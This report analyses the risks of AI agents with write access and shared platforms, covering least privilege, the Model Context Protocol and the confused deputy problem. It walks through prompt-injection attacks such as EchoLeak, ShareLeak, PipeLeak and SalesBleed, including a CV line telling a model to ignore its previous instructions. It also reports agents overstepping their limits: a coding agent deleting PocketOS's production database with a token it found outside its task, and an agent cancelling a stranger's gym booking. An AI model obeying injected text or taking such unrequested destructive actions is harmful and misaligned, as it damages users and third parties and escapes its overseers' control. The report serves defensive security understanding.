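# Risks of giving AI agents write access and of running them on shared platforms

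## Agents, tools, permissions and platforms

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools, which are functions such as a search, a database query or a payment. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which takes in text and produces text. An agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an employee submits receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and files the expense. When the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to look up the expense policy before it tries again, a step nobody specified in advance.

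Many organisations first give an agent read-only access, which is permission to retrieve information without changing the system that holds it. Later they add write access, which is permission to make lasting changes outside the agent, such as editing a record, sending a message or making a payment. Later still, when several departments have agents, the organisation runs them all on one shared platform. Adding write access and moving to a shared platform each change what can go wrong, who can cause it and who must be able to stop it.

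By late 2026 agents can handle long tasks, and they are used heavily in software engineering. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In November 2026 METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. Software engineering made up nearly half of the roughly one million tool calls that Anthropic sampled, and customer service no more than a few per cent. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 public tools and found that the share of downloads going to tools that change something rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads measure installations, not calls, so the upward trend is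 more reliable than the percentages themselves.

### One request, step by step

The first version of an online shop's AI support agent might only be able to search customer cases. An employee could ask it, for example, whether a customer has reported a lost parcel before.

An agent's harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. This is roughly the definition in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), and this report uses it from here on. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under.

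The harness puts together a request to the model with the shop's standing instructions, the employee's question and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. This agent's list has one tool, say `search_cases`, which takes a customer number. The model replies with a tool call, which gives the tool's name and a value for the argument in a format that a program can read. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

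The harness then runs the search. It presents a credential to the case database, which checks the credential and returns the matching cases. The harness adds the cases to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. The model may then produce another call, such as a search with a different customer number, or a final answer for the employee. The loop normally ends when a reply contains no call.

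Ordinary software therefore stands between the model's output and any effect on the world. The harness can block a call, and the database can reject the credential even if the harness has a fault. Customers have less control over some tools. For web search and a few others, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and the customer's application usually gets information about what ran only afterwards. A customer who wants to prevent such a call must beforehand limit the tool or leave it switched off.

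### Credentials, scope and least privilege

A credential is a key, token or password that a program uses to prove to another system that it may make a request. Its scope is the set of operations and data it covers. The support agent's first credential might cover only reading customer cases. If the model produced a refund call by mistake, the payment system would reject it because the harness would have no credential that system accepts.

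How long a credential lasts matters as well as what it allows. A key that several agents share for years is convenient, but a thief could also use it for years, and the logs will not show which agent was acting. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials, each valid for one task and one receiving system. It also advises keeping longer-lived credentials out of the context window, the text the model works from, because the model can repeat anything in it.

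Even a narrow credential allows mistakes within its scope. For example, a token that permits refunds also permits wrong refunds. OpenAI makes the same point about tools, writing that "a tool connection is not permission to use every capability it exposes."

Least privilege is the principle that each program should have only the access its approved tasks require. It recurs throughout *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts. The guidance gives two short examples of violations: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox. In a longer scenario, an organisation tries to reduce friction by giving a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it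 reviews those permissions only at the first deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments while the logs attribute these actions to the trusted agent.

The principle of least privilege, which says a program should have only the permissions it needs, is old, but agents make it harder to follow. A developer can tell which permissions a payroll program needs by reading its code. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so the developer has to guess what it will need. An agent with too few permissions keeps getting stuck, which tempts developers to grant them generously.

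### What the Model Context Protocol does

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. It removes most of the work of writing a separate connection for each pairing of agent and system. Anthropic created it and has since donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The shop wraps its case database in an MCP server, a small program that publishes a list of the tools it offers. Any application with an MCP client can then read the list and call the tools. The MCP specification also allows a server to offer resources, which are data to read, and prompts, which are message templates.

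In an example on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a tool call is a plain web request that names the method `tools/call`, the tool `search` and one argument, the word "otters". Until the protocol version dated 28 July 2026, client and server had to open a session first. Now each request is self-contained and repeats the method and tool name in its headers, so a gateway between agent and server can route calls or limit their rate without reading the body. The same version brings the protocol's authorisation rules closer to OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons on websites.

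The Model Context Protocol (MCP) carries tool calls but does not check whether they are a good idea. Its specification requires applications to get the user's consent before they invoke any tool, but says that the protocol cannot enforce this. Tools may carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", and a client should treat an unlabelled tool as possibly destructive. But whoever runs the server writes the labels, and a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog warns that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. A harness that skips confirmation for "read-only" tools therefore depends on the server's operator to label them truthfully. For hard guarantees, the post recommends network controls and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can touch.

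### How retrieved text becomes an instruction

When the harness sends search results back, the model receives the shop's instructions, the employee's question and the customer's words as one stretch of text. It predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from everything before it. Developers can mark where each part came from and train models to prioritize the marked instructions. But nothing inside the model guarantees that it will treat one part as instructions and another only as material to read.

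Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Security engineers tend to compare this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries solve that problem because the database engine can never treat the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and David C doubts that they ever will. He calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them.

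Injection differs from jailbreaking, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines as getting a model to violate its safety policies. A jailbreaker usually talks to the model directly, while someone who plants an injection may never do so. In the shop's case, the attacker only has to send a support ticket.

Real attacks can look ordinary. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, but claims in passing that the recipient's assistant has full authorisation to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee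 process. The email contains no telltale phrase. OpenAI found that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss attacks this well developed, because detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much protection better models will provide. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would. Yet Fortune (2025) quoted the same company as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The disagreement matters less when an organisation is choosing what to let an agent do, because OpenAI and David C both advise assuming that some attacks will succeed and building the system so that a tricked agent cannot do much.

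David C also passes on a simple rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the support agent from approving refunds, because the agent reads text from customers and customers cannot approve refunds themselves. A shop that wants a refund agent has to break the rule and find other protection.

### The support agent in three stages

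In the first stage, the agent searches cases but does not change them, and an employee reads its answers. A planted instruction can still make an answer wrong. Case data can also reach someone who should not see it. OpenAI warns that requiring approval for an outgoing message does not undo an earlier read of sensitive data.

In the second stage the shop adds a refund tool and a credential for the payment system, and the agent starts to issue 400 refunds a day. The loop, model and harness are unchanged, but the effect of a call now outlasts the conversation. A line in a ticket claiming that a manager has already approved the refund could previously mislead an employee, who might still have checked, but now it can lead the agent to issue the refund itself. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write that a string that is harmless in a sandboxed chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with database write privileges.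 Even without an attacker, if the agent gets one refund in a hundred wrong, the shop pays four wrong refunds a day.

Ordinary engineering can reduce some of these risks. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* recommends not making the model fill in arguments the application already knows. If the customer has an order open on the screen, the refund function can take no arguments, and the shop's code supplies the order number. A tricked model could still trigger a refund the customer does not deserve, but it could not pick a different order. A fixed cap on refunds per customer, enforced outside the model, limits the loss further. An agent's blast radius is the harm that remains possible with all such enforced controls in place.

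In the third stage, other departments want agents too, and the shop ends up with 40 of them on one platform. This changes nearly every part of the earlier arrangement, in which the refund agent was a single workflow with one purpose, one owner and its own credentials. If it misbehaved, the head of support could switch it off and hardly anyone else would notice.

| | Single workflow | Shared platform |
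|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Customer refunds | Many, across several departments |
| Owner | Head of support | Each department for its own agents, a platform team for the common parts |
| Identity and credentials | The agent's own | One identity service for all agents |
| Runtime and tools | Separate | The same servers and tool catalogue |
| Policy | Rules for this agent alone | Common rules for every agent |
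| Logs | In the support team's systems | In one common store |

Running agents on a shared platform lets one team see every agent and write each rule only once, but a weakness in one place can spread. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, without a thorough review, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored earlier, and because little separates it from other agents, the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is invented, but none of its elements is unusual. Someone has to be responsible for keeping each department's data and agents apart, which engineers call tenant isolation. Where an outside provider runs the platform, OpenAI assigns much of that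 responsibility to the provider. The customer still has to decide who may use each agent, what data it may access and when a person must approve its actions.

Either change can happen without the other, although the shop made them in this order. A company can run 40 read-only agents on one platform, or a single refund agent with no platform. Write access increases the harm one agent can do, while a shared platform increases the number of agents and departments that one fault can reach. The platform also complicates shutdown. When the refund agent goes wrong in the third stage, shutting down the common runtime would stop the refunds, but it would also stop the 39 other agents that were working correctly.

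## What changes in the threat model when an agent can write

A threat model describes who could cause harm through a system, by what route, and how much. While the shop's support agent can only search cases, the main concern is who sees customer data. The refund tool also puts the shop's money at risk, along with the records that depend on it. A tool's name doesn't reliably show whether it reads or writes, so both terms need exact definitions.

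### Where reading ends and writing begins

A call can be treated as a write if it leaves something outside the agent that another person or program can act on, and as a read if it retrieves information without doing so. Counting every lasting change as a write would include almost every call, because most databases record each query in an access log. People reasonably ignore that log entry because nobody acts on it and it gives nothing to an outsider.

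In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses "sink" to mean the endpoint where a call has its side effect. File writes, shell commands and database operations are sinks, and so is handing a task to another agent. Delegation may not edit any record, but the agent that receives the task may have permissions that the first agent lacks.

Fetching a web page can be a write, even if the tool is named `fetch` or `search`, because the page's address can carry text to a server that can keep it. If an agent fetches a page from an attacker's server and the address contains a customer's phone number, the agent has in effect sent the attacker that number. Restricting the agent to trusted sites does not always prevent such leaks. In June 2026 The Next Web described SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that reads a company's emails, chats and files.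 The attacker hid instructions in a link to Microsoft's own site, and the data left through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A filter that checks domain reputation would have passed the link, and a policy that trusts Bing would have allowed the outgoing request.

Saving a draft leaves the decision to send it with a person only if no other program acts on the folder. If the shop's mail system sends everything in a certain folder at six each evening, an agent that saves a draft there is sending an email. Santos-Grueiro's rule is to treat a field as harmless data only when the receiving system demonstrably does nothing with it. A field that can set off a bot, a webhook (an automatic notice to another program) or a later agent fails this test.

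Displaying a message can be enough to leak data. In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) relays a case in which Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent email the user's own inbox without approval. These emails could contain images stored on outside websites, and when the user opened an email, the mail program requested the images. Those requests could carry data to an attacker, including download links that open a company file without a login.

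Anything that a later run or another user will read should count as a write, which means drawing the boundary around a single run rather than around the agent and its memory. An agent with lasting memory is then never strictly read-only. Taken literally, the definition excludes a note that the agent saves to its own memory, because the memory is part of the agent. But later runs will read the note, and an attacker who influenced it will influence them too. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered an example from August 2026 called CoSnitch, in which the security firm Varonis combined malicious links with lasting changes to Copilot's memory to get at sensitive data. Microsoft has patched it.

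Some tools that developers call "read" tools have side effects. Opening a customer's email may mark it as read, so an employee who works through only the unread messages will never answer it. A database query can call a stored function that changes rows. Creating a download link gives the agent no new access, but it lets anyone who has the link open the file. The shop can avoid much of the guesswork about which tools change data by giving the agent a read-only database account, because the database will then reject changes no matter what the tool is called.

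### The argument that writing is a change of kind

*Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, rates the threat surface of read-only agents as "significantly lower" than that of agents with write permissions. That is a difference of degree. The stronger claim that write access changes the kind of harm an agent can do rests on four premises.

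The first change is that harm can extend beyond confidentiality to integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who should not have it, integrity means keeping information and systems correct, and availability means keeping them usable. Tenable (2025), a security company, built a test travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making agents, and gave it restrictive instructions. Tenable's researchers got the agent to reveal payment card data and to book a trip for $0. The leak required only read permissions, but the free trip required permission to change a booking.

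An agent with write access can damage a system's integrity even without an attacker. The six-agency guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent whose goal is to maximize uptime, which might turn off security updates because installing them requires a restart. A read-only agent could at worst recommend this, and an administrator could decline.

Write access lets an agent do harm that it can complete alone and that remains after it stops. A read-only agent can also damage integrity, by giving a false answer that leads an employee to make a wrong refund, but the employee still has to act on that answer. It can damage availability by flooding a database with searches until other users cannot get through, but service returns when the searches stop.

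The second premise is that what an agent writes persists. If the support agent misreports a parcel's status, the employee can ask again. But if it writes the wrong status into the case, everyone who opens the case later starts from the error, and some will base further decisions on it. A deletion can be worse, as when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company.

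Third, one action can trigger others. A refund may set off an email to the customer, an entry in the accounts and a correction to the stock count. Taking the money back doesn't reverse any of these. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, several agents that plan, retrieve and execute keep passing unclear tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some then invent results, which other agents accept as true, and one agent picks a malicious tool that spreads the damage. Cascades can also involve agents that only retrieve data, but a cascade that never reaches an agent with write access ends in bad text, wasted computing and possibly leaked data.

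An audit log, the record of who did what, may not show that an agent was tricked. When a tricked agent issues a refund, the payment system records a valid credential, a permitted operation and an amount within the limit. Unit 42 warns that because organisations trust their own agents, they will probably not notice suspicious behaviour until something breaks.

The premise about logs is the weakest, because it applies to reading as well. A tricked agent also reads files under a valid credential, and the theft may stay hidden for longer because reading breaks nothing. The one difference is that other people and systems treat a written entry as authoritative. Once an agent has approved a contract under its own legitimate identity, the supplier will start delivering. But that is a case of one action triggering others, so the premise about logs adds little of its own.

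### Disclosure cannot be undone either

Reading can also do permanent harm. Nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again, whereas a shop can sometimes recover a wrong refund. OpenAI's enterprise guide notes that disclosure "cannot always be undone" even where the read changed no system.

EchoLeak is the best-known example. The security research group Aim Labs published it on 11 June 2025, according to Zenity, another security company. An attacker sends an email to someone at a company that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot. The employee doesn't need to open it. When they later ask Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material that seems relevant. Text planted in the email then leads Copilot to include confidential data in its output in a form that sends the data to the attacker. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't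 have to click on anything. The attack did not require Copilot to have a tool for editing records, moving money or sending mail.

Attacks of this type often use images. The agent's answer contains an image whose address includes the stolen data. As with Copilot Cowork's emails, the leak happens when software displays the text, because the software then requests the image from the attacker's server. Zenity traces the technique to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing.

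Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but the same team later found three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Simonovich (2026) published in December 2026 in *ReLeak* for the network security company Cato Networks. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. The code ran in a sandbox that, according to its documentation, blocked outgoing traffic, but traffic got out anyway. Microsoft closed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak.

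The objection refutes one part of the argument, the claim that irreversibility separates writing from reading. Some disclosures are permanent, and some writes are easy to correct.

However, EchoLeak is not purely a case of reading. The request that carries the data out is a write by the test given earlier, since it leaves the attacker with something to act on. A company could have considered Copilot read-only because it changed no records, and missed that displaying an answer could send data out. The argument still does not hold completely, because an agent that shows one employee another's salary has disclosed it permanently, even though no request has left the company.

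The premises about integrity, availability and triggered actions still hold. EchoLeak would have left a company's records correct, so the company could have kept working from them while it dealt with the leak. After a series of bad writes, it may not know which of its records are correct. This is a different kind of harm but not always a worse one, since a hospital might well prefer a hundred wrong appointments to one leaked psychiatric file.

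The objection also affects the shop's first stage, in which the agent only searches cases. An agent that reads both private data and text from strangers needs limits on where its output can go, even before it gets write access.

### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

The shop needs to estimate how much it could lose, as well as what kinds of harm could occur. OpenAI's August 2026 guide proposes three measures for comparing deployments.

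An agent's reachable surface, or reach, is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. Its effective blast radius is the harm it could still cause with enforced controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

Only enforced controls limit how much damage an agent can do. A refund limit in the payment system holds even when the agent is tricked or mistaken, whereas such an agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt not to issue large refunds. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that reads planted text telling it to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The agent may attempt both, but neither reaches production if the code repository's rules block unsafe changes and the agent has no authority to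 merge its own work. The agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change that a reviewer has to catch.

OpenAI's other example involves no attacker. An agent that processes a company's approved invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, every component lets the payment through. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would recognise this as a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop because no rule covered the case. The agent may infer that the renewal helps with its task and go ahead.

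A spending limit does not properly measure the risk of an agent making commitments on a company's behalf. If the agent renews a contract that costs $40 now and binds the company for three years, the largest effect is the three-year commitment, but the payment log shows only $40. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to paying approved invoices and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

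For the support agent, the measures become numbers once the shop has fixed its limits. Suppose it enforces the following:

- The case database returns at most 1,000 customer cases to the agent in any 24 hours.
- The payment system accepts refunds from the agent of up to $50 each, and at most 500 of them in any 24 hours.
- An employee must approve any larger refund.

Suppose also that three days can pass after the first wrong action before someone notices it and cancels the agent's credentials. This detection time is realistic for a shop whose accounts staff do not work at weekends. Finally, suppose the employee's screen loads nothing from outside, so the image trick fails.

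In three days the agent can retrieve 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 cases, with or without the refund tool. The refund tool adds a possible loss of 3 × 500 × $50 = $75,000.

| Measure | Agent that searches cases | Agent that also issues refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Customer cases, the search tool, employees' screens | The same, plus the payment system and customers' payment accounts |
| Effective blast radius | 3,000 cases shown to employees who should not see them, and wrong answers that employees act on | The same, plus $75,000 in wrong refunds, delays to genuine refunds, and larger refunds that an employee approves because of a false summary |
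| Maximum completed effect | Disclosure of 3,000 cases within the shop | Disclosure of 3,000 cases or payment of $75,000, whichever the shop considers worse |

The maximum completed effect is more than the $25,000 the agent can refund in 24 hours, because the allowance renews without anyone's approval. The total can keep growing by up to $25,000 every 24 hours until an employee steps in.

An employee has to approve a $900 refund, so the agent cannot complete it alone and the refund is not part of the maximum completed effect. The loss is still part of the blast radius, because the shop loses $900 if the employee approves the refund based on a false summary from the agent.

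Ordinary mistakes cost far less than this worst case. If the shop makes 400 refunds a day and one in a hundred is wrong, it makes 12 wrong refunds in three days and loses at most $600. The worst case assumes that something, such as a successful attack or a faulty update, makes the agent issue wrong refunds at full speed. If the 400 genuine refunds still went through each day, the daily limit of 500 would leave room for only 100 wrong ones, and the shop would lose up to $15,000 over three days. If the wrong refunds come first, the loss approaches $75,000 and honest customers cannot get their money, which is a failure of availability.

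The calculation also shows which improvements are worth paying for. Cutting the detection time from three days to one hour would not by itself reduce the maximum loss, because the agent could issue all 500 refunds within that hour and the shop would still lose $25,000. Adding an hourly limit of 40 refunds would reduce the maximum loss to 40 × $50 = $2,000. The 400 genuine refunds could still go through if they were spread over ten hours or more.

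These figures combine all causes. One attacker with one customer account may be able to take far less. If the shop's code supplies the order number and the payment system allows one refund per order, an attacker would need either 1,500 orders or a way to influence the agent across many tickets at once to reach $75,000.

### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a trusted program tricked into misusing its own permissions. The term comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write files in a protected system directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output there under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had not stolen a password, and the compiler had stayed within its permissions. It had no way to detect that it was using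 its own permissions for a request that should have been limited to the user's.

The Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, in which an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, follows the same pattern. The attacker can send the agent carefully made requests instead of breaking into the payment system, and the agent carries out those requests with permissions no normal user has. The payment system confirms that the procurement agent may approve payments, but nothing checks whether the person behind the request may do so.

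The damage spreads further because other agents rely on the procurement agent's output. An agent that schedules deliveries might treat an approved contract as settled and act on it. Detection takes longer because only the trusted agent appears in the logs.

The same guidance describes a simpler case in which nothing is compromised. A company gives an agent broad write access to the files on its devices so that the agent can install software updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security update and, in the same message, to clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both, even though the employee could not have deleted the logs directly. Narrower file permissions for the agent would have prevented the deletion, as would a check on whether the employee was allowed to request it.

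A thief who steals a credential can use it from anywhere until someone cancels it. In a confused deputy attack, the attacker never holds the credential and has to trick the agent into misusing its own access. Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach therefore helps prevent theft but doesn't stop an attacker from working through the agent.

Santos-Grueiro calls the underlying fault "authority laundering", in which information that should serve only as evidence ends up authorising an action. An agent can use a log to find out which file caused an error, but the log should not determine which administrative tool the agent uses or whether a change is marked as approved. In the shop, a customer's ticket can be evidence that a parcel is missing, but a sentence in it about a manager's approval should not count as approval. A format check will not catch the problem, because a refund request containing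 a false approval can have all the right fields.

Logs can help if they record more than the agent's name. OpenAI recommends that audit evidence connect the person who started the work to the agent, the task, the action and its effect. With such a record, someone investigating the firewall case would see an ordinary employee's request next to the deletion. This makes detection faster but does not prevent the deletion.

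Agents that can only read can be confused deputies too. In EchoLeak, an outsider who could not open the company's files got Copilot to use its own access to them. When an agent has write access, an outsider who manipulates it can also use its permissions to take actions.

### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

Capsule Security disclosed two attacks in April 2026. Both started from web forms and used agents that could read records and send email. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) drew on Capsule's disclosures.

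ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio agents that processed submissions to a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents and lists. The attacker writes instructions in an ordinary form field, such as the comments field. The software combines this text with the agent's own instructions, and the model treats it as part of them. The agent then reads customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected SharePoint lists and emails them out. In Capsule's tests, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious but did not stop the agent from sending the data.

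Capsule reported the flaw in November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times, a small news site. Microsoft applied the fix itself, so customers had nothing to install. STAR Labs' entry on the vulnerability, *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), lists an official fix and no known exploitation.

Microsoft rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces the breakdown of the score, which lists a high effect on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. The agent sent an email, which is a write, but the score reflects what happened to the data, which stayed correct and usable. In ShareLeak, write access thus caused the kind of harm people associate with reading. If the tricked agent had also had permission to edit the same lists, it might have corrupted them.

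Claw Times reported that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. CSO Online's account doesn't mention this failure, only that data left despite the safety warnings, so the claim needs better evidence. According to Capsule's researchers, the root cause is the lack of separation between instructions and data. This more general weakness is not in dispute, and a patch to one product does not fix it. Customers still decide which lists an agent can read and whether it may send email outside the company.

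PipeLeak worked similarly on Agentforce, the agent product from the sales software company Salesforce. The attacker puts instructions in a public form meant for potential customers (leads). When an employee asks the agent to review the new lead, the agent follows those instructions, retrieves lead records and emails them to the attacker. Capsule showed that the attack could take many records at once, so one form submission could expose much of a sales database.

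Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the way data leaked "configuration-specific", because customers could already choose to have a person confirm the agent's actions. Capsule replied that constant manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and that the defaults were insecure. Both have a point. An optional safeguard protects only the customers who switch it on, but a company that wants an agent to email strangers unsupervised has accepted part of the risk. Claw Times reports that Salesforce later made human confirmation the default for email actions, and quotes the company as having "remediated the specific scenario described".

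Confirming emails blocks only one way for data to leave. Five months later the security company Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, which also began with a public lead form in Agentforce. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes how the data left through the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's address in this directory. If the site's name contains stolen data, the lookup alone can deliver the data to whoever runs the directory server for that name. The method requires no email, and it also got past Salesforce's filter for untrusted web addresses until the company fixed the filter on 18 August 2026.

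A year earlier, researchers at the security company Noma had used the same kind of form in an attack called ForcedLeak (The Hacker News, 2025). They hid instructions in the form's description field and extracted sales data to a web domain related to Salesforce. In twelve months, researchers took data out of Agentforce through a web domain, email and the address directory, each time using instructions submitted through a form that anyone could fill in.

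The form has to stay open to strangers because its purpose is to collect their enquiries. Customers have more control over what the agent can look up. Zenity's researchers requested only company names and deal sizes in their test, but they note that they could have requested anything the agent's query tool can reach, which in a typical installation includes the company's accounts and contacts.

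## Destructive mistakes and whether they can be undone

Even without an attacker, an agent can destroy data by making a mistake that its permissions allow. Defences against prompt injection do not help, because there are no planted instructions to catch. The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 is the most useful case to study, because the company that lost the data and the company that hosted it both published detailed accounts.

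### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database with Railway, which hosts software and data for companies. The day after PocketOS lost its production data, its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

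On Friday 24 April, a coding agent at PocketOS was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. PocketOS ran the agent in Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume (a unit of disk storage), although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

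The agent searched for a credential that Railway would accept and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it also worked for every other operation on the account, including deleting production data (the live data that customers depend on).

The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs use the service. The request contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

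The backups seemed to have been deleted with it. Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories held by Stripe, a payment company. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them.

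Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could get the data back. Crane announced on Monday 27 April that Railway had recovered it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that the data was back, apparently in full.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands without being asked, and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this reply as a confession. A model generates such an explanation from the conversation so far, as it does any other text, so the explanation may be accurate without being a record of what caused the earlier step. The request the agent sent and the project's settings are better evidence. By Crane's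 account, the settings contained explicit safety rules, and the agent sent the request anyway.

### Where the two accounts differ

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token covered the whole account, and that one call deleted the volume with no way to undo it. He and Crane disagree about the backups, the tokens and who was responsible for the security gap.

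Crane wrote that the backups had gone, but he was writing before the recovery and describing what he could see. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects. He does not state which copy Railway used for the recovery, but the recovery shows that a recent one had survived. Still, a backup that customers can neither see nor restore is of little use to them during an outage.

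Crane claims that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project that a customer can limit to one environment, such as staging. If he is right, Railway already offered a token that would have kept the agent out of production, though he concedes that its process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Crane's complaint is still partly right, because none of the tokens Abdelwahab describes is limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. Credentials limited to a single task, discussed in the next section, would fix this.

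Abdelwahab also argues that Railway had already built safeguards and that the agent skipped them by calling an older part of the API. Crane replies, in effect, that Railway was encouraging customers to connect agents to that same API through its MCP server, which it had promoted the day before the deletion. Abdelwahab says the MCP server offers only a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is too strong, because although a fixed set of tools rules out some actions, an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

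After the incident, Railway began delaying volume deletions made through the API by 48 hours, as it already did for those made through the dashboard. It now delays deleting the backups as well. If this delay had been in place in April, Crane's reaction within ten minutes would have been fast enough to stop the deletion.

### A waiting list, 48,000 files and a television series

Three later news stories resemble the PocketOS case, but the evidence for them is much thinner.

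In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man named Andrew had asked an agent running on OpenClaw, free software for personal agents, to book gym classes for him. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* dates the event to 30 April, six days after the PocketOS deletion, and names the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes its reply: "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already." The agent explained that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list.

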